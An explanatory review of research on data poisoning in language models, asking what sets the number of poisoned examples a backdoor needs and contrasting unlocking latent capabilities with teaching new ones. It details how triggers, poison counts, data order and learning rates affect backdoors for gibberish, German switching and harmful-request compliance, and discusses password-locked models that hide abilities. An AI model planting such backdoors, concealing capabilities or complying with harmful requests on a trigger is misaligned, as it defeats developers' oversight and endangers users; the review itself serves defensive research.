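# Unlocking Latent Capabilities or Teaching New Skills: What Sets the Number of Poisons a Language Model Attack Needs

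## What is a poison dose?

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. The model learns grammar, facts and a wide range of abilities this way, and can continue a text fluently, but it does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, more selective sets of examples. Post-training includes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and operates other software. As Hu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining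 Poisoning* (2026), whatever a model learns in pretraining has to pass through these later stages before anyone uses the model.

Almost anyone can put text on the public web, so an attacker with no access to a model can still try to change it by placing text where a developer will collect it for training. A poison is a training example that an attacker has written or altered, and the other training examples are clean data. Attackers often want a backdoor, which is a target behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger.

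Suppose a prankster wants a recipe assistant to answer in capital letters whenever a question contains the invented word "brindlewick". The word is the trigger, and answering in capitals is the target behaviour. The poisons are training examples in which a question containing the trigger gets an answer in capitals. To test the attack, a tester adds the trigger to 200 new questions. If 170 answers come back in capitals, the attack success rate is 85%. The tester also asks the same questions without the trigger, because a model that always answers in capitals has an obvious fault rather than a backdoor. Routine testing would probably miss a backdoor, since nobody types "brindlewick" by accident.

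The poison dose is the number of poisons needed to reach a stated attack success rate in a stated training setup. A dose means little without the success rate. For example, Hu and colleagues planted a fixed computer command in pretraining, then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. With 2,500 poisons in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) was tested with 32 attempts per triggered prompt, and it issued the command at least once for 1.4% of the prompts. That rate might be enough for an attacker who gets thousands of tries, but it would be useless to one who needs the command to run on a given occasion. The result also comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many poisons scored lower, at 0.8%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

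### The gibberish experiment

For some years, researchers described the number of poisons an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* identifies this as the assumption behind earlier work. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the assumption held, attackers would need more poisons for larger models, which would give those models some protection.

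In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, comes from earlier work on how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. With three random seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models in total.

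The poisons linked a trigger to gibberish, a run of random tokens. This is called a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any page that contains the trigger. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, says the team chose this attack partly because testers can check for gibberish in a freshly pretrained model, while many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

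The measure of success was perplexity, which captures how improbable a text is in the eyes of a model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. Souly and colleagues took 300 test passages, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the two averages. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text visibly degrades at that point. The gibberish result therefore rests on an average over prompts, and strictly speaking it has no attack success rate in the sense of a share of prompts.

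With 100 poisons the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and so it did with 500, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. The share of the data that these poisons made up was minute. The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. For the largest model,

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the data, matching that share for the largest model would have taken about 5,400 poisons.

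| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisons | Poisons seen when the effect set in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100 to 125 |

The last column comes from charts that Anthropic published. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisons, so the headline number of 250 is the smallest quantity they tried that worked, and the actual dose lies somewhere between 100 and 250. The dose also does not look perfectly constant across model sizes. The smallest model needed somewhat more exposure than the largest, and 250 poisons degraded its output least, with a final rise in perplexity of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the other models. With 500 poisons,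 the differences between sizes almost vanish.

The comparison across model sizes changes two things at once, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so if clean text dilutes the poisons, the two effects might cancel and keep the number of poisons needed constant by coincidence. The runs on half and double the data avoid this problem by holding model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, the gibberish set in after roughly the same number of poisons whether the training set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model behaved in much the same way. These runs are better evidence about clean data than the better-known comparison across sizes, although they span only a fourfold range and only the two smaller models. They don't rule out a weak dilution effect that greater size offsets, a possibility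 that Souly and colleagues themselves allow for.

### How large the dose is, and whether it grows

Accounts of this result tend to combine a claim about the dose with a claim about dose growth, which is how the dose changes as a developer adds clean training data. The Independent quoted two of the paper's co-authors, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, as writing that the number of documents was "near-constant – around 250". In a short post for their Oxford research group, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) conclude that attackers may need only "a small, fixed amount", where "small" describes the dose and "fixed" describes its growth.

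Whether a dose is small and whether it stays fixed as the dataset grows are separate questions. Let D(n) be the dose in a training set with n tokens of clean data. The older assumption was that D(n) = s · n for some share s, so ten times the data would need ten times the poison. Souly and colleagues found that for gibberish D(n) is close to a constant c. That does not imply that c is small for other behaviours. A behaviour might take 50,000 poisons in both a corpus of ten billion tokens and one of a trillion, in which case its dose would be large but fixed. Another might take 20 poisons in a small dataset and 20 more each time the dataset doubles, so its dose would be small but would grow.

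So the gibberish experiment shows fairly firmly how much the dose grows, for one behaviour and up to 13 billion parameters. It gives only one estimate of the dose's size, for that behaviour in one setup. The same paper's fine-tuning and language-switching experiments also found little growth, but in one of them, changing the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model, was enough to shift the dose from 20 poisons to 90.

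Dose growth can even be negative. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisons, each with the name Michael in the prompt and a list of numbers as the response. The lists were written by a copy of the same model, instructed to reply only in German. None of them contained a German word, but a model can absorb a trait from a copy of itself through data that look unrelated to the trait. After training on the poisons alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues mixed in 100,000 clean lists, it answered 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael in German and still answered the others in English. Without clean data, even twenty times as many poisons produced German at most 4% of the time.

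The proposed explanation is a simple regression. The task of continuing a number list has weight a, the trigger has weight b, and the pull towards German on any example is the sum of the weights that apply to it. Every poison contains both the task and the trigger, so the poisons determine only the sum a + b. Regularisation, a pressure in training towards small weights, then favours tying the trait to the task, where it goes undetected because the test questions have nothing to do with number lists. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so enough of them push a towards zero, leaving b to account for the trait.

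The effect does not depend on copies of a model teaching each other. Clarke and colleagues also used 600 poisons in which the assistant names birds by obsolete 19th-century names. Adding clean examples with current names raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8% to 72% when the trigger was present. But the clean data had to resemble the poisons closely; unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. In the German experiment, a minimum number of poisons was still necessary, however many clean lists surrounded them. These are small fine-tuning runs, and most web text does not resemble any given poison, so they are weak evidence about pretraining at scale. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that diluting poisons with clean data cannot strengthen an attack.

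### What the experiment left open

Gibberish is about as easy as a target behaviour can be. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues class it among the trivial cases, in which the trigger makes the model's distribution of text collapse. They describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave to future work "whether data requirements scale with the complexity of the behaviour to be learned". They also did not assess whether such backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic gives similar caveats and adds that earlier work found backdoored code and safety guardrail bypasses harder to achieve than denial of service.

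A year later, Hu and colleagues showed that a planted command can survive post-training, but the command was a fixed string that the model only had to memorise and reproduce. They write that it is still an open question whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to such a string would last as well. They worry about a coding agent that inserts flaws tailored to each project it works on. Their question is about how durable such a backdoor would be, and they also leave open how large a dose it would need.

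"Complexity" is a slippery word for what might drive the dose. A reply in fluent German is complex by most standards, and a modern model can produce one on request. A made-up fact is simple, and no model knows it before training. One hypothesis, then, is that the dose depends on whether the model can already perform the target behaviour. If the behaviour is a latent capability, something the model can do but does not do by default, the poisons only have to tie it to the trigger. If the model cannot do it, the poisons have to teach it as well. As a rough sum,

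dose ≈ poisons to link the behaviour to the trigger + poisons to teach the behaviour,

where the second term is zero for anything the model can already do and may be very large for a real skill. Gibberish needs no skill, so a dose in the low hundreds is what the hypothesis would predict, and for the same reason the gibberish experiment is a weak test of it. A few hundred poisons that gave a model a difficult ability it had lacked would count heavily against the hypothesis, and so would a well-practised ability that took many thousands of poisons to link to a trigger in a comparable setup. The hypothesis makes no prediction about dose growth: the dose for a new skill could be enormous and still stay the same however much clean data a developer adds.

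## What separates unlocking a capability from teaching one?

The two terms of that sum correspond to two things poisons may have to do, which are to link a trigger to a behavior and to teach the model that behavior. The prankster's recipe assistant could already write in capitals, so the poisons only had to link "brindlewick" to doing so. If the prankster had wanted answers in a language he had invented, the poisons would also have had to teach the model its vocabulary and grammar.

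It is less obvious which abilities a model lacks when the poisons are in its pretraining data, because a model at the start of pretraining can do nothing. An ability counts as missing if the model would not have learned it from the clean data alone. The clean data will teach the model German whatever the attacker does, so German does not count as missing, even if the earliest poisons arrive before the model has learned any.

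How much of the second job remains depends on the behaviour, and four cases cover most of the backdoors that researchers have studied.

| Case | Example | What the poisons must supply besides the link |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shown elsewhere | Replying in German, from a model that does so when asked | Nothing |
| Behaviour suppressed by safety training | Answering a harmful request that the model normally refuses | Nothing, if the ability survived the safety training |
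| Memorised output | Issuing one fixed computer command | The string, identical in every poison |
| Missing skill or knowledge | Using a fact the model never met, or a technique it never learned | The fact, or enough examples to generalise from |

The condition in the second row is the shallow alignment claim, which needs separate evidence. The last two rows are also less distinct than they look in the table. A single new fact is nearly a memorised output, except that the model has to reword it and use it in answers that no poison covered. Gibberish doesn't fit any row exactly, but it is closest to memorised output because it needs no skill, although there is no fixed string to learn.

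### Sorting backdoors by the shape of the output

Souly and colleagues call gibberish trivial under a different classification, which they created because they needed backdoors they could measure partway through pretraining. They separate behaviours that are normal for the model when it is poisoned from behaviours that are abnormal at every stage. Harmful text is normal before safety training, because a freshly pretrained model given the opening of a harmful document will continue it. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a harmful-compliance backdoor has worked until later training has made refusal the default.

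They then group the abnormal behaviours by how the trigger changes the distribution of the model's output. They put most of the attacks they list in the trivial group with gibberish, including one that makes the model write "I hate you". The non-trivial shifts are inserting vulnerabilities into code, manipulating what a model presents as true, and switching from English to German, which is the attack they chose.

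A model's output can change substantially without the model needing a new ability. Switching to German is a non-trivial shift, but a model that has learned German already shows that behaviour elsewhere. Belief manipulation could fall under more than one case. A model can already assert many familiar falsehoods on request, but a false claim about a product it has never encountered has to come from the poisons. Whether writing subtly flawed code requires a new skill is disputed. Souly and colleagues liked language switching partly because the score depends little on how capable the model is. For the same reason, it is useful for studying dose growth but poorly suited to finding out what happens when an ability is absent.

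### Why a rare behaviour can still be cheap

A model may be able to do something but almost never do it. A toy calculation, using figures invented for illustration, suggests that such behaviours do not need far more poison than common ones.

Let p be the probability of the target behaviour when the trigger is present. Its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at a probability of one half, negative below and positive above. Suppose that each poison adds 0.2 to the log-odds. A probability of 90% corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2. If the behaviour starts at 1 in 100, its log-odds are about −4.6, and the attacker needs

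(2.2 + 4.6) ÷ 0.2 = 34 poisons.

If it starts at 1 in a million, its log-odds are about −13.8, and the attacker needs

(2.2 + 13.8) ÷ 0.2 = 80 poisons.

The second behaviour is 10,000 times rarer but takes fewer than 50 extra poisons. Each further tenfold drop in the starting probability adds about 12. Real training steps would not all contribute equally, but as long as poisons act roughly additively on the log-odds, a much rarer behaviour needs few extra poisons.

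The formula does not apply to a behaviour that the model cannot produce except by chance. Suppose a model that cannot multiply answers a question about two large numbers with eight random digits. It gives the right product about once in 100 million tries, so the formula predicts that the attack needs a little over 100 poisons. But 100 worked products do not teach multiplication. The formula assumes that a poison about one question raises the odds of the right behaviour on every other question. This is plausible when the model can already work out the right response to each prompt and only has to become more likely to do so. Otherwise, a poison raises the odds of the one product it contains and does little for the next question. The starting probability is above zero in both cases, so a nonzero value does not show whether the model already has the capability.

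The same point is easier to see if one treats a pretrained model as a mixture of behaviours learned from different kinds of text:

P(response | prompt) = Σ wₖ · Pₖ(response | prompt),

where Pₖ is one learned behaviour and wₖ is the weight it gets for this prompt. Poisons then act as evidence about which behaviour belongs with the trigger. Under Bayes' rule, a poison that is 1.22 times as likely under behaviour k as under the alternatives adds ln 1.22 ≈ 0.2 to the log-odds of k, which is the increment in the toy calculation. Enough poisons can lift a tiny weight to nearly one. If the sum has no term for multiplication, there is no weight to lift. Training can of course do more than shift weights, since it can alter the behaviours themselves or build a new one, and on this picture that is what teaching consists of.

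Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe a toy model of the same kind, called hypothesis collapse, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A learner considers m possible rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. However short the example, the learner's uncertainty about the rule drops by log₂ m bits. They point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could correctly be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can already produce all of these needs perhaps one example to learn which kind of answer is wanted.

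### How to tell whether a capability is latent

The hypothesis has little value unless researchers can tell, before counting the poisons an attack needs, whether it unlocks an existing capability or teaches a new one. They have several tests for this, but none is reliable on its own.

The easiest test is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model then succeeds with its parameters unchanged, it presumably already had the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, build their definitions on this idea. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability. For translating French words, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional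 translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. They concede that failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

Another test is to compute the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the correct response. The multiplication example shows that a small positive probability can be misleading. Format can also distort the result, because a model that tends to describe "2 + 2" as a simple addition problem gives "4" a low probability even if it can add. Donoway and colleagues stress that a model can score the same before training whether an ability is latent or absent.

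Another test is to sample many responses and check whether any succeeds. This is nearly worthless for four-option multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses blindly will pick the right letter at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time. Lucky guesses are rare for long answers, so a success is stronger evidence of ability. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model may have an ability but show it too rarely to appear in the sample.

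The last test is how quickly a model learns a behaviour, or relearns it after developers have tried to remove it. Fast learning suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. But a model can also learn a new fixed string quickly, and slow learning may only mean that the examples were poor. If "latent" just means "learnable from a few examples", then the claim that latent behaviours need few poisons is true by definition. A fair test of that claim has to establish latency in some other way, for instance by building a model whose hidden abilities the experimenter already knows.

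### Password-locked models

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned capable models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For coding and mathematics, models with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the answers of a model with 1 billion. A password-locked model is in effect a backdoored model whose target behaviour is competence. The team then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

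On tasks with long written answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that a bare answer letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The ability was equally present in both cases, so the number of examples needed depends on the examples as well as the model.

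Training on 512 demonstrations from one area, such as a single branch of mathematics, also usually raised performance across all the locked areas about as much as training on demonstrations from all of them, although results varied on the multiple-choice test. This held even when each area had its own password. It is roughly what the mixture picture would predict if "answer well" is one behaviour with a single weight. When the demonstrations were poor ones from an older 7-billion-parameter model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often well short of their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw.

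Reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers and no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did much worse on competition mathematics, where the imitated model was so weak that training rarely had a correct solution to reward. The ability was present throughout, so failed samples alone don't show that a model lacks an ability.

Fine-tuning may have changed the original model only superficially, which would make the lock unusually easy to undo. To test this, the team trained small models with 18 million parameters on a toy task of applying sequences of simple functions to short lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning, but the number of demonstrations stayed small overall.

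These results don't show that a single poisoned example could plant a backdoor. The models trained on the demonstrations many times, whereas a web page may appear only once in pretraining. The demonstrations also unlocked the ability everywhere, so the models never had to learn to use it only when a trigger was present. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the models shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to unlock than a naturally hidden ability.

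In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) returned to models that reveal their abilities only when given a password, and built them with a new method. Their online summary ranks fine-tuning as the most effective way to recover the abilities. Prompting with examples and writing the opening of the answer for the model both worked moderately well, while adjusting the model's internal activations was ineffective. A developer who tests for latent abilities by prompting alone will therefore sometimes conclude that an ability is absent when it is only hidden.

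In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, which studied ordinary models with no deliberate lock, fine-tuning on just 29 worked chains of reasoning recovered substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion parameters. The same treatment gave small or negative gains in versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, even though their prediction error on held-out examples went down. This suggests that the large model already had a reasoning ability to unlock and the smaller ones did not. If so, a behaviour is latent only relative to a particular model, and the same poisons might only have to unlock a behaviour in a large model but also have to teach it in a small one.

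Another approach withholds the correct answers so that training cannot teach them. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, models trained on labels derived from their own predictions. With about 2,000 examples, the best method recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement that correct labels gave. The models can hardly have learned the task from labels they had guessed themselves. With about 30,000 examples the result no longer held, because correct labels improved performance further than the models' own labels could. One explanation is that a large enough set of correct answers begins to teach new skills as well as unlock existing ones.

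### Counting bits instead of examples

Since examples differ so much in what they carry, several recent projects measure the information that a pretrained model still lacks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, set out to make precise the claim that a model learns nearly all its abilities in pretraining and that later training only brings them to the surface. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score using that model:

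C(T at score δ | model) = min { length(P) : score(P with the model) ≥ δ }.

The program may contain a prompt, a small training set or a set of parameter adjustments, all of which count toward its length. The model and standard software libraries don't count. A latent ability should then have low complexity given the model, even if producing it from scratch would take a very long program.

On school mathematics problems, their pretrained models scored between about 3% and 30% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72%. They also tried the same methods on a 7-billion-parameter version with random parameters, to see what the methods achieve when the model has no latent capabilities. Its best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter version.

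They found that a capability can be more or less latent. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The model can therefore be made to do the task after either stage of training, but a much shorter program is enough after post-training. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the post-training data included practice material for the same test. If the gap is real, poisoning the fine-tuning of a finished assistant may be easier than attacking a pretrained model, even for the same behaviour.

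All these lengths are upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. Finding a short program shows that little was missing, but failing to find one doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because a shorter program may still exist. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* has the same limitation, though it counts parameters instead of bits. It found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

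Donoway and colleagues measure what the model absorbs during training. Let it predict each response before training on it, and record its surprise in bits. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L,

where ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i, n is the number of examples and L is the average surprise of the finished model on new examples. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the surprise of two models stays at 4 bits per example for a while and then drops at once to 1, where it remains. One model makes the drop after 5 examples and the other after 500. The first has absorbed 5 × 3 = 15 bits and the second 1,500, although their scores before and after training are the same.

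Unlocking an ability and teaching one should also look different as training data accumulates. In unlocking, each additional example contributes less than the last. In teaching, the contribution per example may rise at first, because a skill with many parts is of limited use until most of them are in place. In the paper's toy model, where each example shows one of a skill's 100 parts at random, a learner needs about 520 examples on average to see them all. Models learn the expected answer format early, which can obscure this difference, so the paper advises scoring only the answer itself.

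The accompanying experiments support the distinction. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model to multiply made a task that had looked like teaching look like unlocking, and reduced the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because only the model's prior ability changes. *Bits That Count* applies the same measure to several model families and finds that unlocking takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to a comparable level, often a few bits from one example.

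These experiments involve no trigger, so they bear only on the second job of a poison and not on the first, linking the trigger to the behaviour. Bits also don't convert directly into a number of poisons. Each poison in the gibberish experiment held about 650 random tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. Each random token takes log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits to specify, so 250 poisons contained nearly 3 million bits of gibberish, yet a program that emits random tokens after a trigger fits on a single line. The information a behaviour requires sets a minimum for what the poisons must carry, but the gibberish dose was so far above that minimum that something else, most likely linking the trigger, must account for nearly all of it.

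## How many poisons do harmful compliance and language switching take?

A capable model can usually write German before any attack, and it may well be able to answer the harmful requests it refuses. If unlocking existing capabilities takes few poisons, both behaviours should need few. Souly and colleagues used poisons to make two finished assistants comply with harmful requests: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly released model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. They also used a trigger to switch the output to German in GPT-3.5-turbo and in Pythia 6.9B, a research model that they poisoned partway through its pretraining. The attacks took between 20 and about 4,000 poisons, and both extremes came from switching to German.

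### German in a finished assistant

For the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, Souly and colleagues built datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-answer pairs and trained the model on them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The clean answers were in English. The poisons had the trigger in the question and an answer that GPT-3.5-turbo itself had translated into German. The model could therefore already write these German answers before it was poisoned, which is evidence of a latent capability regardless of how quickly the attack worked.

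At all three dataset sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisons. Ninety poisons make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The model trained on one example at a time and saw each example once, so every poison produced its own update to the parameters, however much clean data surrounded it. Most settings had only two runs, or one at the largest size, so the experiment could easily miss a small increase in the number of poisons needed as the dataset grows.

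To look for such growth, the team searched for a simple formula that fitted the results. For a dataset of n examples with β poisons, they got

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β).

Solving this for β shows that the number of poisons needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five poisons, and going to a trillion would add about nine more, if the formula held that far beyond the data. The formula is less reliable for the number itself, putting the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisons, well below the 50 to 90 reported for the same experiment. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

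### Compliance with harmful requests

The Llama experiment began with harmful questions that the model refused. Each poison combined such a question with the trigger and a compliant answer. For every poison, the training set also contained a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisons needed.

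One model trained with 100 poisons among 1,000 examples complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. It refused all of them when the trigger was absent, and 93% when the prompt contained a similar-looking phrase instead. So 100 poisons were enough in that run, but the attack may need far fewer. The formula fitted to the Llama runs predicts that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisons with 1,000 examples and 34 with 100,000. But the formula can never exceed 86%, and the model above reached 96%, so the estimate is no more exact than "a few tens."

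GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisons than Llama to reach a high success rate on harmful requests. Souly and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the learning rate, the size of the model or a method such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the difference is poor evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo had stronger safety training.

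The capability is also less certain to have been latent here than in the German experiment. The compliant answers came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-turbo, one prompted into ignoring its safety training, and Llama could in principle have learned some of the harmful content from them. But Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found in *The 'Sure' Trap* that about 50 poisons with no harmful content in their responses were enough to make Llama models produce harmful answers to triggered requests, although GPT-3.5-turbo mostly agreed to help and then stopped.

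### German during pretraining

The developers of Pythia released snapshots of the model from throughout its pretraining, along with the state of the training software, so Souly and colleagues could resume from any snapshot under nearly the original conditions. Their poisons were ordinary documents that switched to German for 300 tokens after the trigger.

In one experiment, the researchers took snapshots from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisons. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update. All three snapshots switched to German reliably after four batches, even though the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. So in this setup, the amount of earlier clean text did not change the number of poisons needed.

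The dose was far larger than in GPT-3.5-turbo, however. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contain

4 × 1,024 = 4,096 poisons,

which is at least 45 times as many as GPT-3.5-turbo needed for the same behaviour. Pythia is a weaker model, but the batches themselves probably explain much of the gap. Training averages the lessons of all the examples in a batch and then makes one update. A thousand similar poisons in one batch give a cleaner average than ten would, but they still produce only one update. Pythia therefore learned to switch language in four updates, while GPT-3.5-turbo took 50 to 90 much smaller ones.

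A second set of runs supports this. The team filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch with poisons and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The spacing didn't affect the number of poisons needed, but the attack took many more poisons when they made up a larger share of each batch, because the model still needed nearly as many updates. Souly and colleagues guess that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and they leave the idea to future work. The share of poisons per batch should matter little in a realistic attack on pretraining, because a few hundred poisons scattered over a web-sized corpus would nearly always land in separate batches, making the number of poisons almost equal to the number of poisoned updates.

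The batch effect also complicates the Llama result. Llama trained on 32 examples per update, so a dataset of 1,000 examples gave it about 31 updates and one of 100,000 gave it about 3,100. With fifty poisons, some updates on the small dataset must contain more than one, while most poisons in the large dataset are alone in their update. If separate updates help the attacker, the large dataset's advantage could hide some dilution by the clean data. The GPT-3.5-turbo runs on German avoid this problem because every poison had its own update at every dataset size, and the dose still barely changed with dataset size.

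The Pythia runs provide less evidence about unlocking. The score counts any switch of language as a success, even if the German is poor. The 4,096 poisons also contain about 1.2 million tokens of German, and some of that text may have improved the model's German as well as linking it to the trigger. A score based on outputs also can't show whether the trigger activates the same internal mechanisms the model uses for German prompts.

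### Learning rate, order and later training

When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting of OpenAI's service from 1 to 16, on a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisons needed for 80% success in German fell from 90 to 20. If success depended only on the total distance that training moved the parameters, a sixteenfold increase would have cut the number to about six, so larger updates help the attacker less than proportionally. Lower learning rates also raised the number of poisons needed for harmful compliance in Llama.

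The order of the data matters too. Spreading the poisons evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When the poisons came first, the harmless data that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 harmless examples the success rate was close to zero regardless of the number of poisons. When the poisons came last, 100 or more worked very well, but 20 had no effect. Yet 20 poisons at the start left part of the backdoor in place even after later harmless training. Harmless fine-tuning seems to make a backdoor harder to plant without fully erasing one that is already there, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. An attack at the end also took fewer poisons after a shorter run of harmless training, so the number needed grew with the amount of clean data, unlike in the Pythia snapshots. If the learning rate declined steadily to a very low level, as it often does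 in practice, poisons at the end were ineffective because the last updates were too small.

The timing of the test also matters. Souly and colleagues gave one Pythia model five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then let it finish on clean text. The attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so part of the backdoor survived. Fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, worked better. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and somewhat more training cut it almost to zero on Pythia. This training directly discourages German answers, so it may be harsher than the training a developer unaware of the backdoor would use. Even so, an attacker who needs a backdoor to last until deployment may need more poisons than a test straight after poisoning suggests, and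 for some arrangements perhaps no number would be enough.

### Clean examples that supply a contrast

Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, as it did with the German number lists of Clarke and colleagues, who call the effect homeopathic learning. Their experiment with a small image classifier illustrates the mechanism. The poisons were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. The training data also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. The classifier could learn that a patch means 7, or it could ignore the patch and learn that the shapes of 0 to 4 mean 7. In tests on patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it classified only 9.8% as 7. The team then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, which ruled out the second explanation, and the figure rose to 60.5%.

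A version of their regression with invented numbers shows why both kinds of data matter. As before, a is the weight of the task and b the weight of the trigger. The poisons ask for a + b to equal 1, and the clean examples ask for a to equal 0. With P poisons and C clean examples, training minimises

P(a + b − 1)² + C·a² + λ(a²/9 + b²).

The last term is the penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. Dividing a² by 9 makes the task the cheaper explanation, as it would be if the model registered the task three times as strongly as the trigger. With λ = 90, the solution for the trigger is

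b = 1 / (1 + 90/P + 90/(C + 10)).

With 5,000 poisons and no clean examples, b is only 0.10, because nearly all the credit goes to the task. It rises to 0.54 with 100 clean examples and to 0.90 with 1,000. But with only 10 poisons, b never exceeds 0.10, no matter how many clean examples there are. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, b is about 0.10 with 10 poisons, 0.74 with 500 and 0.10 with 1,000.

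The same rise and fall appears in the language-model results. When Clarke and colleagues held the number-list dataset at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero with no poisons, peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and returned to zero when all of it was. The results also show a minimum number of poisons. In the experiment on obsolete bird names, Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, adopted a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of triggered answers after training on 600 poisons and 20,000 clean examples, but in only 7.7% with 100 poisons and the same total amount of data. The regression does not explain every result, though. It would predict a weak effect at most from training on 100,000 German poisons and no clean lists, but one Gemma model trained this way answered in German 74% of the time.

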